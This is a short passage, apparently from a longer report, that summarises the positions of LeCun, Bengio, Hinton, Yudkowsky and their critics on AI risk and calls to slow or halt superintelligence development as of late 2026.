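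By October 2026 the main speakers had mostly hardened their positions. LeCun was building world models at AMI Labs and still dismissing fears of AI dominance, while Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, two of the executives he had accused of fear-mongering, called for a slower pace. He was sceptical of their other warnings too, and Fortune (2026) reported in May that he didn't expect AI to cause a jobs collapse any time soon. Bengio had founded LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system would not need a perfect objective because it would not be an agent. In October 2025 he, Hinton and Russell also signed a statement from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it. Yudkowsky went further, and his 2025 book with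 Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for stopping altogether. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that people worried about AI still had no standard argument for a critic to respond to.
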